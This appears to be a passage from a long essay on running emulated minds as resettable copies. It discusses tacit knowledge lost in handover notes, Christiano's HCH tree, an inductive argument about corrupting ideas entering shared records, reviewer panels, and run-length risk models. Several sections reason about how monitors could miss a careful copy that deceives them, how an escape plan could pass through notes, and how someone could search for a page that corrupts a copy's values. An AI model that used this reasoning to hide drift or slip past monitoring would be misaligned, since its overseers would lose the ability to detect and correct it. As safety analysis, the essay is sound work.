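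The GAO blamed management at least as much as forgetting. The NNSA had planned to open a new factory early enough to relearn the process, but it opened about a year late, which left half the planned time for relearning. The warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. Only $22 million of the $69 million went on solving production problems, and the rest went on developing a substitute and keeping an assembly plant ready. The NNSA had also ignored a lesson from an earlier programme, that assumptions like "we did it before so we can do it again" are often wrong.

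The NNSA denied having lost the recipe. It said that it had closed the old factory and had to start again from nothing, and that retirements had made this harder (its reply is reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009). The Center read the GAO's findings as evidence of mismanagement, not missing expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico complained in *Curating the Stockpile* that people had used the loss to argue for new warheads, when the laboratories only needed to give the work some emphasis. Both organisations campaign on nuclear weapons, and the NNSA is defending its own record, but the dates and costs support much of what they say.

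According to a 2009 article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal, the original purification process had left a small impurity in the material, and a later step depended on it. The original workers had never documented or controlled the impurity. The new process removed more of it, which made the product worse. Once investigators understood this, they added the right amount.

Fogbank is a poor example of tacit knowledge, because the original staff did not know what they failed to pass on. But it does show another weakness of notes, which is that they omit whatever the writer is unaware of. Suppose the mathematician changes a setting in her proof-search program on Tuesday, forgets about it, and makes very good progress that week. The operators erase the office on Friday, and the next copy follows the notes exactly but makes no progress. A complete automatic log of the office would help her because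 it would record the forgotten change, which better writing could not do.

The weapons laboratories have tried to save what their staff know. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported on the Knowledge Preservation Project, an archive that scientists started because they feared their skills were fading. In *You can't download a brain*, Gibson (2023) described staff at Los Alamos making videos of experienced workers. One organiser said that a machinist with forty years' experience knows how a good part smells and how the sparks should look, and that learning this takes hands-on work. The article reports that about 2,000 people have taken a related training course, but it gives no measure of what anyone learned from the videos.

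### Ten minutes each

In these cases, readers usually had weeks or years and could sometimes phone the writer. Between September and November 2018, the research organisation Ought tested a harsher arrangement in which volunteers worked on a programming problem in relay. Each had ten minutes, then handed a shared document and the code to someone who had not seen the earlier work.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. The game's inventor had suggested finding the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. He expected to make little progress on it in ten minutes but was 75% confident of solving it in five hours. The problems in the experiment would have taken one of the players, working alone, 20 to 90 minutes.

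The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of combined work, or 12 hours per solution. Comparing this with a person working alone is unfair because the organisers divided the players among too many problems. The average problem received only 72 minutes of work, and 15 never had more than five people. Ought did not run a proper comparison and concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

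Individual chains are more informative than the total. The longest involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, and it failed with one line of code still wrong. Finding the error required understanding the whole program, and no player had time for that. On another problem, the answer was off by only about one part in a hundred million.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that he could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began labelling their notes so that others could tell which parts to skip, and some used their turns to tidy the document.

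The mathematician has five days, which at eight hours a day is 240 times as long as each relay participant had. She can read ten pages and still have almost the whole week left. But the relay problems were easy for the people who attempted them, and a research problem could take months to understand well enough for anyone to see the wrong line.

AI agents now work in another kind of relay. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so developers have agents write progress notes during long programming jobs. A new session, with no memory of the last, reads the notes and continues. This is closer to the Monday arrangement than Ought's experiment was, because every session starts from the same trained model. But the model reads in seconds what would take a person an hour, and a session usually does not change the model's trained connections, so it has no newly practised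 skill to lose. Successful handovers between agents are therefore evidence that notes can carry the state of a project, but hardly evidence that they can carry what a person learns by doing.

### A tree of short-lived copies

The theory behind Ought's work avoids the long chain. In 2016 Christiano, whose isolated deliberator appeared earlier, described a man called Hugh with a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called the arrangement HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". He thought it was the best way so far to specify precisely what a person would conclude with enough careful thought.

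In practice, the tree has to stop somewhere. Suppose each copy has ten minutes and may ask three questions, and the tree goes five levels below the first copy. It then contains

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 copies,

who together do about 61 hours of thinking, though none of them works for more than ten minutes. If each answer is 200 words long, a copy reads 600 words, which takes two and a half minutes. The reading stays the same however deep the tree goes, while in the relay it grew with every player.

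This works only if people can divide hard problems into parts that make sense on their own. Ought used the term "factored cognition" for the idea that people can do this. For example, someone solving one part of a physics problem should not need to know that the problem is about physics. In 2019 Ought ran experiments of this kind with software called Mosaic, in which each user sees only one question in the tree.

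Small mistakes are one difficulty. If each of the 364 copies has an independent 1% chance of making an error that ruins the final answer, the chance that none of them makes one is 0.99³⁶⁴, or under 3%. Copies could check each other's answers, but each check takes time, and they would miss errors caused by a blind spot they all share.

Tacit knowledge is a deeper problem, because nobody in the tree spends long enough on a subject to develop a feel for it. Supporters hope that a great deal of explicit reasoning can replace intuition, and sometimes it can, but it can cost far more. Suppose a proof needs three steps with 40 possible approaches at each, and an experienced mathematician can see that only two are worth trying. She would have to examine 2³, or 8, routes, while a tree without her experience would have to examine 40³, or 64,000. At ten minutes a route and the forum essay's $40,000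 an hour, her search would cost about $53,000 and the tree's about $427 million.

Christiano did not know whether a version built from a real predictor would be as capable as the predictor. He also saw a conflict between capability and safety, because a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

Short tasks also make it easier to train an AI system to play Hugh's part, because developers can collect far more examples of what a person does in ten minutes than of what she does in ten years. They would train a system to imitate the person, let many copies work together in a tree, then train a new system to imitate the whole group, and repeat. The new system might learn to do the group's work faster, which is something like acquiring intuition. But it would be a changed mind, so the operators would have to test it again.

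### When the writer is also the reader

Unlike the laboratories, the weapons designers and the relay players, the mathematician writes for herself, which should help with the relational kind of tacit knowledge. She and her reader use the same abbreviations, attended the same lectures and have the same idea of what "obvious" means. She can write "try the trick from my thesis" and be certain that the reader knows which trick. But the advantage has limits even without a reset, since the relay participant who struggled with long documents compared the experience to returning to his own work after a break.

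By Friday, an emulated mind writing notes for a later copy of herself may no longer remember what was unclear to her on Monday. After five days with a new equation, she will leave out steps that have become automatic. Ordinary authors have the same problem, but an emulation's operators can test the draft notes on a fresh copy of her while the Friday copy is still running. When the fresh copy gets stuck, the Friday copy adds what is missing. The operators then end the fresh copy and test the revised notes on another.

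A four-hour trial would cost about $160,000 at the forum essay's price, compared with about $4 million for a full run from Monday to Friday. Repeated trials would also show which tacit knowledge she could have written down but forgot to. If fresh copies still fail after several revisions, she probably cannot put the rest into words. Nobody has tried this, and it would be hard to imitate with ordinary people because they would remember the week.

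Surgery in 1953 left Henry Molaison unable to form lasting memories of what happened to him. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over three days although he did not remember having done it before. The mathematician's condition after a reset is almost the reverse, because the skill is lost along with the memory and only a description remains.

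An accurate description can still fail to pass on the practice that gave it meaning. Suppose an emulated researcher writes for her next copy that a certain substitution usually fails near a rough boundary. To her, those words sum up thirty attempts, including three that worked and how odd the equations looked each time. The next copy gets only a rule and the word "usually", so she may apply the rule where it doesn't hold, or waste a day rediscovering why it is true.

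Worked examples would help more than rules. The Friday copy could choose ten of the thirty attempts and leave them as exercises with the answers hidden, so the next copy gets some of the practice in an afternoon. But she would have to repeat the exercises every week, and some skills need more than a week of practice.

Explanations can even do harm. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, people in a chain tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes, and each could pass on only limited information. The wheels improved even though people's understanding of them did not. Passing on a theory of how the wheel worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person stopped experimenting. The theories were often wrong, and the mathematician's would usually be better. Still, if she writes confidently that an approach is hopeless,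 her copies may not try it for years, because each is inclined to trust an author who thinks exactly as she does.

### More notes than anyone can read

Even perfect notes take time to read. If each run adds 5,000 words and reading time is limited to ten hours, a reader can finish the notes from 28 runs at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for ordinary prose. Mathematics is slower to read, and at 60 words a minute the reader can finish the notes from only seven runs.

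Suppose the mathematician ignores the limit and reads everything at the faster speed. After a year of weekly runs, reading the folder takes about 18 of her 40 working hours. If news of her field takes another 12, as in the earlier example, she has about ten hours left for research. After about 115 runs, the folder alone takes all 40 hours.

The total amount of new work she can do is also limited. Her working time shrinks by about 21 minutes with each run, so she can do roughly 2,300 hours of work, or 58 full weeks, before it reaches zero. If she wrote less as her working time shrank, the limit would be about twice as high, but she would approach it ever more slowly. Running her faster doesn't help, because reading still takes the same share of her subjective week.

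She therefore cannot read everything. The table compares four ways to limit her reading after 400 weekly runs, which would take nearly eight years at human speed.

| What she reads | Words | Time | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the notes | 2,000,000 | 139 hours | She cannot finish within the run |
| A 250-word summary of each run | 100,000 | 7 hours | 95% of the text |
| A 250-word summary of every 20 runs | 5,000 | 21 minutes | All but about a dozen words for each run |
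| A 50-word index entry for each run, and five full sets of notes | 45,000 | 3 hours | Anything she does not know to look for |

Summaries work well for results. A dozen words can record that a theorem is true or a method failed, and she can rely on the theorem without knowing how she found it. They are much worse for the small details that turned out to matter in the laser and Fogbank, because a summariser leaves out whatever seems unimportant at the time.

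Rewriting the same summary every week loses further detail. If each new version keeps 98% of the details that later copies will need, and the omissions are random, only about 36% will survive 50 rewrites. Writing each new summary from the original notes would prevent these losses from adding up, but someone would have to read the notes each time.

Indexing records keeps the originals available. According to Gibson, the research centre at Los Alamos has more than 15 million items in its collections. Looking at each for a minute would take one person over 28 years without sleep, so a reader has to search for what she wants. The mathematician could search her folder in the same way without an internet connection. But readers have to know what to search for. The 41st relay player could not have searched for a bug that nobody had noticed, and the new Fogbank team had no reason to look up an impurity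 that the original workers had never recorded.

A reader who commented on the relay experiment suggested having one in every few participants only organise the notes. For the mathematician, this could mean spending every tenth run on the archive. That would use 10% of her working time, compared with the 45% that reading the full folder would take after one year. The copy doing the editing could read old notes in full, test them on fresh copies and mark which warnings are based on proofs and which on hunches.

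She would also decide which notes to pass on to hundreds of later copies. Nobody will notice if she drops a note because she misunderstood it, and every later copy will read any harmful idea she keeps because it looks useful.

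## Keeping bad ideas from spreading through the records

A reset erases a copy's memory of a mistake, but whatever she wrote about it stays in the folder. If the week 30 copy argues persuasively for a mistaken idea, the week 31 copy will probably believe it too, because she has the same weaknesses, and so will the copies after her.

Written mistakes can last a very long time. Luu's *Testing v. informal reasoning* mentions one in the first theorem of Euclid's *Elements*. Euclid builds a triangle from the point where two circles cross, but none of his stated assumptions guarantees that they do. Students learned the proof for about two thousand years before mathematicians wrote down the missing assumption. The gap did little harm, because the circles do cross and the theorem is true. It probably lasted because the drawing makes the crossing look obvious. A mistake in the mathematician's folder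 about whom to trust could be just as hard for her copies to see, and much more harmful.

One commenter on Christiano's tree of short-lived copies considered which ideas would survive as each copy rewrites what the last one wrote. An idea that works only in its exact wording is lost at the first careless paraphrase, so the ideas that last are those a reader can reconstruct from a slightly garbled version. The commenter therefore expected dangerous ideas to look like exaggerated forms of ordinary human nature, rather than something like a pattern of flashing lights that hypnotises people into passing it on. One such idea in the folder might be that "we" understand the problem better than the people outside, which flatters every copy who reads it.

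Rewriting also favours such ideas over useful details. In the earlier example, 36% of the details survived 50 rewrites. An idea that every reader restores loses nothing, so its prominence relative to those details nearly triples.

### An argument by induction

An online discussion of Christiano's work among three people produced an argument that corrupting ideas might never get into the records. One participant objected in the opening post that Christiano's scheme relies on simulated humans, who are not reliably safe themselves. A second participant, the proposer, accepted this and agreed that fixing problems until nobody can think of another is an unsatisfying way to establish safety. The proposer then sketched what a positive argument for safety might look like, and a third participant criticised it.

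In the sketch, the mathematician is part of a tree in which each copy spends an hour splitting a question into smaller questions for other copies.

1. Take every page of text that the outside world might send in. Call these the natural pages.
2. Give reasons to think that an hour with a natural page is very unlikely to change her values much.
3. Add every page she would write after an hour with a natural page, then every page she would write after an hour with one of those, and so on without end.
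4. Give reasons to think that she never deliberately turns a harmless page into a corrupting one.
5. Guard against her doing it by accident.
6. Conclude that none of these pages corrupts her, so no copy in the tree has drifted.

This argument works like mathematical induction, where a statement holds for a starting case and passes from each case to the next. The starting case is that almost no single page of ordinary text corrupts a person within an hour. The step from one page to the next depends on the emulated person's motives. Turning a harmless question into a dangerous one would take real work, and she would not want to do it unless something had already corrupted her. An uncorrupted first copy therefore has no reason to corrupt the second.

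The argument is convincing for some subjects. The proposer's examples were problems in the board game Go and conjectures to prove. No Go position will change anyone's values, and neither will the smaller positions it is split into.

Elsewhere the argument is weaker than a mathematical induction, because corruption is very unlikely rather than impossible, and the small chances add up. In the tree of 364 copies described earlier, if one page in a million corrupts its reader, the chance that at least one copy is affected is under 0.04%. If one page in a thousand does, the chance is just over 30%. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth. The proposer called the argument frustratingly informal and thought the best evidence against it would be a failed attempt to strengthen it.

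The argument also does not fully cover the Monday arrangement. A copy in the tree sees one page for one hour, while the mathematician may read a folder for ten hours and think about it until Friday. Twenty pages that are harmless separately could still persuade her of something when read together.

### Where the induction can fail

The critic first asked what "natural" could mean that would make the starting claim both true and useful. The proposer answered that it covers whatever the rest of the world might send, and that nobody has to recognise a natural page when it arrives. But if the world contains other very powerful reasoners, they could write a page that corrupts her. The proposer guessed that the claim holds if there are no such reasoners, but added that anyone running the system should want a much better answer than a guess.

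The critic argued that even that condition is too weak, because someone without a powerful reasoner might be able to write a corrupting page using only a model of the person and a crude search method. For example, a thief with the mathematician's saved state could show a page to a fresh copy, change some sentences, show it to another and keep whichever version influenced her most. Ten thousand one-hour trials would cost $400 million at the price given in the forum essay. An imitation of her, trained on her writing, would cost far less to experiment on and might be accurate enough. The operators would therefore need a larger lead over everyone else than the proposer had in mind, and the critic saw no way to know how large.

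The operators might run a similar search by accident. A good way to recover unwritten knowledge is to test draft notes on fresh copies and revise them until the copies understand. But if the operators revise until the copies *agree*, they are selecting for persuasive notes. They should score the notes on whether a fresh copy can use them to solve a new problem, not on whether she finds them convincing.

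The critic's next objection was that a copy may corrupt herself by thinking. Copies that live for an hour can match someone who thinks for years only if they pass information to each other. One of them may have a philosophical epiphany that is false and corrupting, and pass it on. She would believe she was sharing an important discovery, with no intention of turning a harmless page into a harmful one, so the proposer's argument from motive does not cover this case.

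The proposer had suggested running the same task many times with small random variations and taking a vote, as a partial remedy. Like the majority votes described earlier, this helps against random errors. But the critic pointed out that the emulated person may be prone to certain bad arguments, either by nature or because living in a simulated office is so strange. If each copy has a 70% chance of reaching a certain false conclusion, a majority of five will reach it 84% of the time. Voting then makes the error more likely to enter the folder, and makes it seem more credible because a majority agreed on it.

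The mathematician's answers also affect her later inputs. Once people have read her answers, what they send her next is no longer natural in the required sense. To keep the induction going, operators would have to block every path from the first answer to the second question, or argue separately that the part of civilisation the answers pass through is not corrupting either. An outsider could send her a series of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to design a page that corrupts her.

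Resets make this attack easier because each copy of the mathematician sees only the latest question. An ordinary researcher who received fifty strange questions from one person over a year would start to wonder why. A copy can't notice that pattern, so the operators have to log who asked what and look for it themselves.

The proposer called all these objections reasonable, said the one about returning outputs was the biggest problem for the argument's structure, and admitted to having no good response. The critic conceded only that some argument of this kind might be possible if the operators had no competitors and could tolerate being very inefficient, but thought it would be much harder to make than the proposer suggested.

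### Five hundred runs

If the induction cannot guarantee a clean archive, operators need to know how fast errors would build up. Assume that each weekly run has a 0.1% chance of adding a lasting error, meaning one that later copies read, believe and never remove. The figure is only an illustration. Over 500 runs, or nearly ten years at human speed, the chance of at least one lasting error is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

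This understates the archive's effect. Without records, a 0.1% failure rate would spoil an average of 0.5 runs out of 500. With records, an error that enters in week 100 also affects the 400 runs that follow. The average is then 107 affected runs, more than 200 times as many, calculated by adding up the probability for each run that an error has entered by that point.

Somebody could review each week's notes before they go into the folder. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the errors she is able to see. A reviewer who shares none of the author's blind spots can see every error. A copy of the author has the same blind spots, which the table assumes cause half of the lasting errors.

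| Who reviews each week's notes | Lasting errors per run | Chance of at least one in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1% | 39% |
| One copy of the author | 0.055% | 24% |
| Ten copies of the author | 0.05% | 22% |
| One different person | 0.01% | 5% |
| Two different people, independent of each other | 0.001% | 0.5% |

The second to tenth copies catch almost no additional errors, because the first has already caught most of what any of them could see. One outsider does better than any number of copies, though real outsiders would not be fully independent either. If 5% of the author's errors come from assumptions that everyone in her field shares, no number of reviewers from that field can bring the chance of an error getting through below about 2.5%.

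Reviewers also reject good work. If two outside reviewers each independently reject one sound note in ten, the folder loses 19% of its sound notes. Most of those lost will probably be the surprising ones, which the next copy is least likely to work out for herself.

### Rules for the folder

Besides using better reviewers, operators can restrict what sort of material the folder may contain. Each of the following rules would remove some errors but would also have drawbacks.

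| Rule | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source of every claim | Repetition that looks like confirmation | Several hours of each run |
| Separate findings from arguments about values | Corrupting arguments that pass as results | Warnings and moral insights |
| Admit only checkable results | Persuasive mistakes | Hunches, explanations and most of philosophy |
| Use reviewers who are other people | Shared blind spots | More scans, or slower human readers |
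| Keep every old version | Silent changes, errors found late | Little storage, but harmful pages survive |

Recording sources matters more for copies than for ordinary colleagues. Suppose the week 12 copy guesses that a conjecture is false. The week 13 copy reads this and adds that it seems false to her too, and by week 50 the folder contains 39 statements of doubt. A new reader might take them for 39 independent opinions, when the last 38 all derive from the first guess. If each note lists what its author had read before writing it, the reader can trace the later doubts back to that guess.

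Recording sources also makes errors cheaper to fix. If the operators discover in week 400 that a note from week 150 was wrong, the 250 weeks of work since then are suspect, and that work cost about $1 billion at the forum essay's prices. If the records show that only 30 of those weeks relied on the note, the operators can recheck those 30 and keep the rest. The records will miss influences that the copies did not notice, such as a confident tone that put all of them off an approach.

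Findings are hard to separate from arguments about values, because a true report can carry an argument. Anyone can check the claim "The operators have ignored my warning about this method three times," but it also gives the next copy a reason to distrust the operators. A strict reviewer would remove it. If the warning was right, though, removing it hides a serious failure from the people best able to press the point. The rule can also block moral learning, since a copy who realizes that the project itself is wrong cannot tell her successors. The operators could send such arguments to outside readers with the power to stop the project. Those readers would face the same persuasion the rule keeps from the copies, but they have colleagues and can take months to decide.

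The strictest rule is to admit only results that a machine can check. Luu argues for something similar because nobody, however clever, reasons correctly all the time, so anything above a certain complexity needs tests. Persuasive writing has no effect on a proof-checking program. But most of what researchers write is prose, and Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod's *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) describes how poorly prose works as a specification for computer systems. Engineers cannot run a test against a paragraph, so somebody has to work out by hand what result it implies. The paper adds that testing covers only a tiny fraction of the cases. If the mathematician may pass on only formal proofs and passing tests, her successor will learn what is true but get no help deciding what to try next.

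A milder version of the rule lets unchecked notes into a separate part of the folder and deletes each one after five runs unless somebody outside confirms it. If one lasting error arose per thousand runs, and all the errors were in unchecked notes, the average number of affected runs in 500 would fall from 107 to about 2.5. A later copy must not be able to renew a note just because she agrees with it, or the tempting ideas will never expire. The limit would also delete hunches that take a year to prove useful.

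Other people could review the notes without being emulated. Two emulated reviewers who each spent ten hours on a week's notes would cost $800,000, a fifth of the price of the run. Two living experts would cost a tiny fraction of that and would not have to die to be scanned. They could keep up with one emulation running at human speed, and perhaps at five times human speed. At 100 times human speed, a week's notes would arrive about every 100 minutes, and the operators would have to use emulated reviewers or accept a very long backlog.

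Old versions of records are needed to check new ones for errors. The blogger Voss describes a method of compressing scanned pages that could change a number without any visible sign. The method saves space by storing similar-looking characters once, so a wrong digit looks as sharp as a right one. Offices had approval to use it on documents and then destroy the paper originals, which left them nothing to compare the scans with. A copy who tidies the folder could do the same damage by shortening "usually fails" to "fails" and throwing away the original note.

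Old versions of the folder also help the operators look for a page that has changed the copies' values. The operators can repeat the earlier check for value drift, this time comparing a fresh copy who has the current folder with one who has an empty folder. If the two differ, the operators try the folder as it stood after run 250. If the answers are still normal, the change came later, so they try run 375, and so on. Nine such steps are enough to search 500 versions. With ten copies for four hours at each step, the search would cost about $14 million, or less than four ordinary runs.

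This search works best if a single page caused the damage. If the folder shifted her views a little every week, each version would look almost the same as the ones before and after it, though the comparison with the empty folder would still show the total change. The operators would have to judge whether any of that change was an improvement.

### Emulations that check one another

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed institutions made of emulations who check one another. He observed that an organisation's aims depend on how its members are arranged as well as on what each member wants. He worried that upgrades might make emulations cleverer but also corrupt their motives, so he proposed giving each new upgrade to a small group first. A panel of emulations without the upgrade would then study the group, and the others would receive the upgrade only if the panel was satisfied. If the upgrade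 proved corrupting, its recipients would lose their part in important decisions, and there would be too few of them to take control.

The operators could test a new set of notes the way Bostrom would test an upgrade. Five copies of the mathematician would read the notes and work with them for a week, while a panel that has not seen the notes watches how the copies behave. The panel would not need to read anything dangerous itself. Because persuasive reasons can change a judge's values, the panel should ask the copies only for their decisions, not their reasons, and the operators should reset the panel's members after each case.

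The panel must also be free of earlier corruption. If its members have read the same folder as everyone else up to last week, a bad idea added a year ago will already seem normal to them. Some members should therefore read only a much older version of the folder, or none of it, and some should be copies of other people. These members will often object to things only because they are new to them, so somebody has to separate those objections from the serious ones.

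Bostrom's arrangement is most useful against corruption that shows quickly and affects few members at once. It would probably miss an idea that takes two years to change anyone's conduct, because the panel cannot hold back every note for that long. A corrupted reader who knows about the panel may also hide her new beliefs.

### Judging a philosophical argument

All these checks depend on telling a good argument from a merely persuasive one. A program can check a proof, but there is no agreed procedure for checking an argument about what an AI should value, or about whether a copy owes her operators honesty. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical problems are and what counts as reasoning well about them. The critic of the inductive argument held that nobody can argue rigorously about a system open to value drift without a deep understanding of metaphilosophy. Such a system will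 be exposed to philosophical arguments, and without that understanding nobody can show that it handles them correctly.

The critic could think of two forms the missing knowledge might take and was not hopeful about either. The first is a set of instructions that people or emulations could follow to work through philosophical arguments safely, with evidence that the instructions work. These would be hard to write because ordinary language is vague and people have undiscovered weaknesses. The second is a formal language for philosophical problems, with algorithms for reasoning in it and a reliable way to translate ordinary arguments into it, which is very far from anything researchers have now.

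A different approach avoids defining good reasoning by judging a practical method against the conclusions a group of people would reach in a safe and supportive place with plenty of time. Operators could try this on a small scale by giving the same moral question to several groups of living people for a month and to a relay of emulated copies. If the relay's answers fell outside the range of the groups' answers, operators would need to explain why. Agreement would show only that the copies reason about as well as people, who have often agreed on terrible things.

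Others doubt that metaphilosophy can be solved. One commenter asked what solving it would mean. Another suggested that people mistake indecision for uncertainty. Someone who is uncertain is missing an answer that exists, while someone who is undecided is torn between ways of thinking, and no further fact would settle the choice. Whether deleting a copy counts as a death may be a question people are undecided about in this sense. If so, a copy who changes her mind about it has made no error. The operators would still have reason for concern, because she no longer holds the views they tested.

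The proposer hoped that useful assurance might come without a full theory. The critic granted that giving up too early would be a mistake, since public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets without having agreed on a key, also looks impossible to most people at first. But the critic warned that cryptographers needed decades to find the right definition of "secure", and that attackers broke all the earliest public-key systems put to use. Safety schemes for AI may be harder to define and test, and one that is nearly right could do harm by making people confident enough to go ahead.

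Christiano's later approach, in which an AI keeps people safe while they deliberate, would let them put off their hardest moral thinking until they are ready. The same policy suits the mathematician, who would work on problems that resemble Go positions or conjectures and leave questions about values to living people. The inductive argument is strongest for problems like these, and a program can check her results, so the records can grow for years at fairly low risk. The living people would have no proof that they reason well, but they would at least not be reading a decade of notes by one author.

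It is unsettled whether people can safely wait. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses whether metaphilosophy must come before anyone trusts AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether their philosophical competence is bound to lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. A contained emulation allowed to pass on theorems but no philosophy would have the same imbalance by design.

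## Choosing how strict to be: safety against output

Restricting the mathematician to theorems would help keep her records clean, but the operators would lose her help with questions that can't be stated as theorems. Most other limits also reduce the useful work she does, so the operators have to decide how much to give up. The length of a run is the easiest limit to analyse. It determines how much of her time she spends catching up and how long a corrupted copy can keep running before the reset.

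### A model of run length

The following model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured any of its inputs. A run lasts *T* working hours, and the copy spends the first *R* of them reading the archive. The useful share of the run is

(*T* − *R*)/*T*.

If ten hours of each run go to reading, the useful share is 17% for a 12-hour run, 75% for a 40-hour week, and over 99% for a working year of 2,000 hours. If output were all that mattered, the operators would never reset her.

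To include safety, suppose the expected harm from a run grows in proportion to *T*ᵃ, where *a* is a number that describes how steeply harm rises with length. Harm per useful hour is then proportional to

*T*ᵃ/(*T* − *R*).

Very short runs do badly on this measure because the copy faces risks while she reads but gets little done. If *a* is greater than 1, very long runs also do badly, because harm grows faster than output. Setting the derivative to zero gives the run length with the least harm per useful hour:

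*T* = *aR*/(*a* − 1).

This is 2*R*, or 20 hours, when *a* is 2, and 3*R*, or 30 hours, when *a* is 1.5. The last three columns of the table show harm per useful hour as a multiple of the lowest possible value for each *a*.

| Working hours in a run | Useful share | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 67% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
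| 40 | 75% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | Over 99% | 1.0 | 5.5 | 50 |

When *a* is 1, harm per useful hour keeps falling as runs get longer, so there is no best length. For the two higher values of *a*, a run of an ordinary working week is at most a third worse than the best length, while a year-long run is 5 to 50 times worse.

### What makes harm grow

The value of *a* depends on the kind of harm the operators fear. Suppose the chance of corruption is constant, at one in 100,000 for each working hour. Then 2,000 hours carry a 2% chance of corruption, whether one copy works them all or fifty copies split them, working a week each. If every corrupted run does the same harm however long it lasts, *a* is 1 and resets make things slightly worse, because the fifty copies do 1,500 useful hours of work for the same risk, compared with 1,990 for the single copy.

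Resets do help if harm grows with the time a copy spends corrupted, for example because she slips a flaw into each day's work. When corruption occurs, it starts on average halfway through the run, leaving about 1,000 corrupted hours in a year-long run but only 20 in a week-long one. The expected number of corrupted hours in the year is 20 for the single copy and 0.4 for the fifty copies together. Expected harm per run grows with the square of the run's length, so *a* is about 2 even though the hourly chance of corruption never changes.

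If isolation also makes corruption more likely as a run goes on, *a* could be even higher. At *a* = 3, the run with the least harm per useful hour lasts only 15 hours.

A sudden escape is closer to the case where *a* is 1. A copy who can send herself out of the office within a minute of changing her mind does the same damage in hour 5 as in hour 500. The operators would guard against that danger better by spending their money on closing channels and testing the saved state. But if an escape takes three weeks of preparation, a weekly reset prevents it, unless the plan gets into the notes.

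### How much safety to buy

Minimising harm per useful hour is too strict if the work is valuable enough. Suppose each useful hour is worth *v*, the harm from a run is *cT*², and the operators have a fixed amount of computer time to use. On average, each hour of running then yields

*v*(1 − *R*/*T*) − *cT*,

which is highest when *T* = √(*vR*/*c*). The lowest possible harm per useful hour is 4*cR*, so the work is worth doing only if *v* is larger than that. If it is *k* times larger, the best run length is 2*R*√*k*.

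With ten hours of reading, the best run lasts 20 hours if a useful hour is worth barely more than the harm. It lasts 40 hours if the useful hour is worth four times the harm, and a full working year only if it is worth 10,000 times the harm. Nobody knows *k*, but the run length depends on its square root, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 changes the run length by only a factor of ten.

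The lowest possible harm per useful hour is proportional to the reading time, *R*. Better notes that halve *R* also halve this harm, so spending money on the archive improves safety as well as output. A trained snapshot also cuts reading time, but it keeps any drift from its training.

The model omits three things. An error in the folder outlives the run, so a reset does not end the harm it causes. Reading may also be riskier than working, and fifty weekly copies spend 500 hours a year with the folder, compared with ten for a single copy. Finally, the model counts every useful hour as equal, although a researcher who has spent eight months on a subject may achieve more in an hour than a newcomer does in a day. All three omissions favour longer runs than the formula does. They also make the exact figure of 20 hours meaningless, so the model is more useful for showing which facts would change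 the answer.

### Four regimes

Operators could choose anything from hour-long runs to an emulated life with no planned end. In the table, "continuous life" means operators don't schedule resets for the emulation, but they monitor her and can stop her.

| Regime | Tasks it can do | Main risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour runs | Checking a proof, reviewing a page of notes, answering a narrow question | Nobody sees the whole problem, so the parts may be sound and the result wrong | Splitting work into pieces, and doing without intuition |
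| One-week runs | Proving a lemma, writing a program, finishing one stage of a project | Errors and corrupting ideas that pass through the archive | About a quarter of working time spent reading |
| One-year runs | Learning a new field, leading a project | Months of work by a copy whose values have changed | Extensive testing, and the loss of a year's skill at each reset |
| Continuous life with monitoring | Nearly anything the original person could do, including choosing what to study | Drift without limit, and monitors who miss it or come to share it | Monitors who keep pace with her for as long as she runs |

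Longer runs are harder to test. At the earlier price of $40,000 an hour, one year of running around the clock costs about $350 million, so 3,000 clean year-long trials would cost about a trillion dollars. Week-long trials cost less but cannot show how a copy behaves in her eighth month, and nobody could test a continuous life in full before starting it.

Monitoring can replace resets if it is fast enough. Under the model's assumptions, with harm proportional to the time spent corrupted, weekly runs produce as much harm per useful hour as a continuous life in which monitors catch each corruption after about 27 working hours on average. At eight hours a day, the monitors would have an average of about three and a half working days to notice that a colleague they have known for years has started to deceive them. They might catch a copy who has become erratic that quickly, but probably not one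 who is careful.

The operators can also use different regimes for different jobs. A mathematician who runs for a week at a time could do the research, while copies of other people, each run for an hour, check her proofs. If a problem needs a year of immersion, the operators could allow one year-long run, accept only results that a program can verify, and discard the copy's other notes.

### Rivals who accept more risk

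Operators can choose how strict to be only if caution doesn't let rivals overtake them. Shulman argues that in a market with cheap emulations, careful operators would lose to less careful ones. As long as a copy earns more than her hardware costs to rent, someone will make another copy, so wages fall until they barely cover the rent. A lineage (all the copies descended from one emulation) can then outbid the others for computers if it is even slightly more productive. If a rival lineage adopts an alteration that raises output but also the risk of insanity or changed values, lineages that refuse it can no longer pay for their hardware. He warns that after enough rounds of this, the survivors might be minds that earlier people and emulations would have considered worthless.

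In such a market, reading time alone could ruin the mathematician. If wages have fallen until they just cover an uncontained rival's hardware, a copy on weekly runs earns only about three-quarters of what her own hardware costs.

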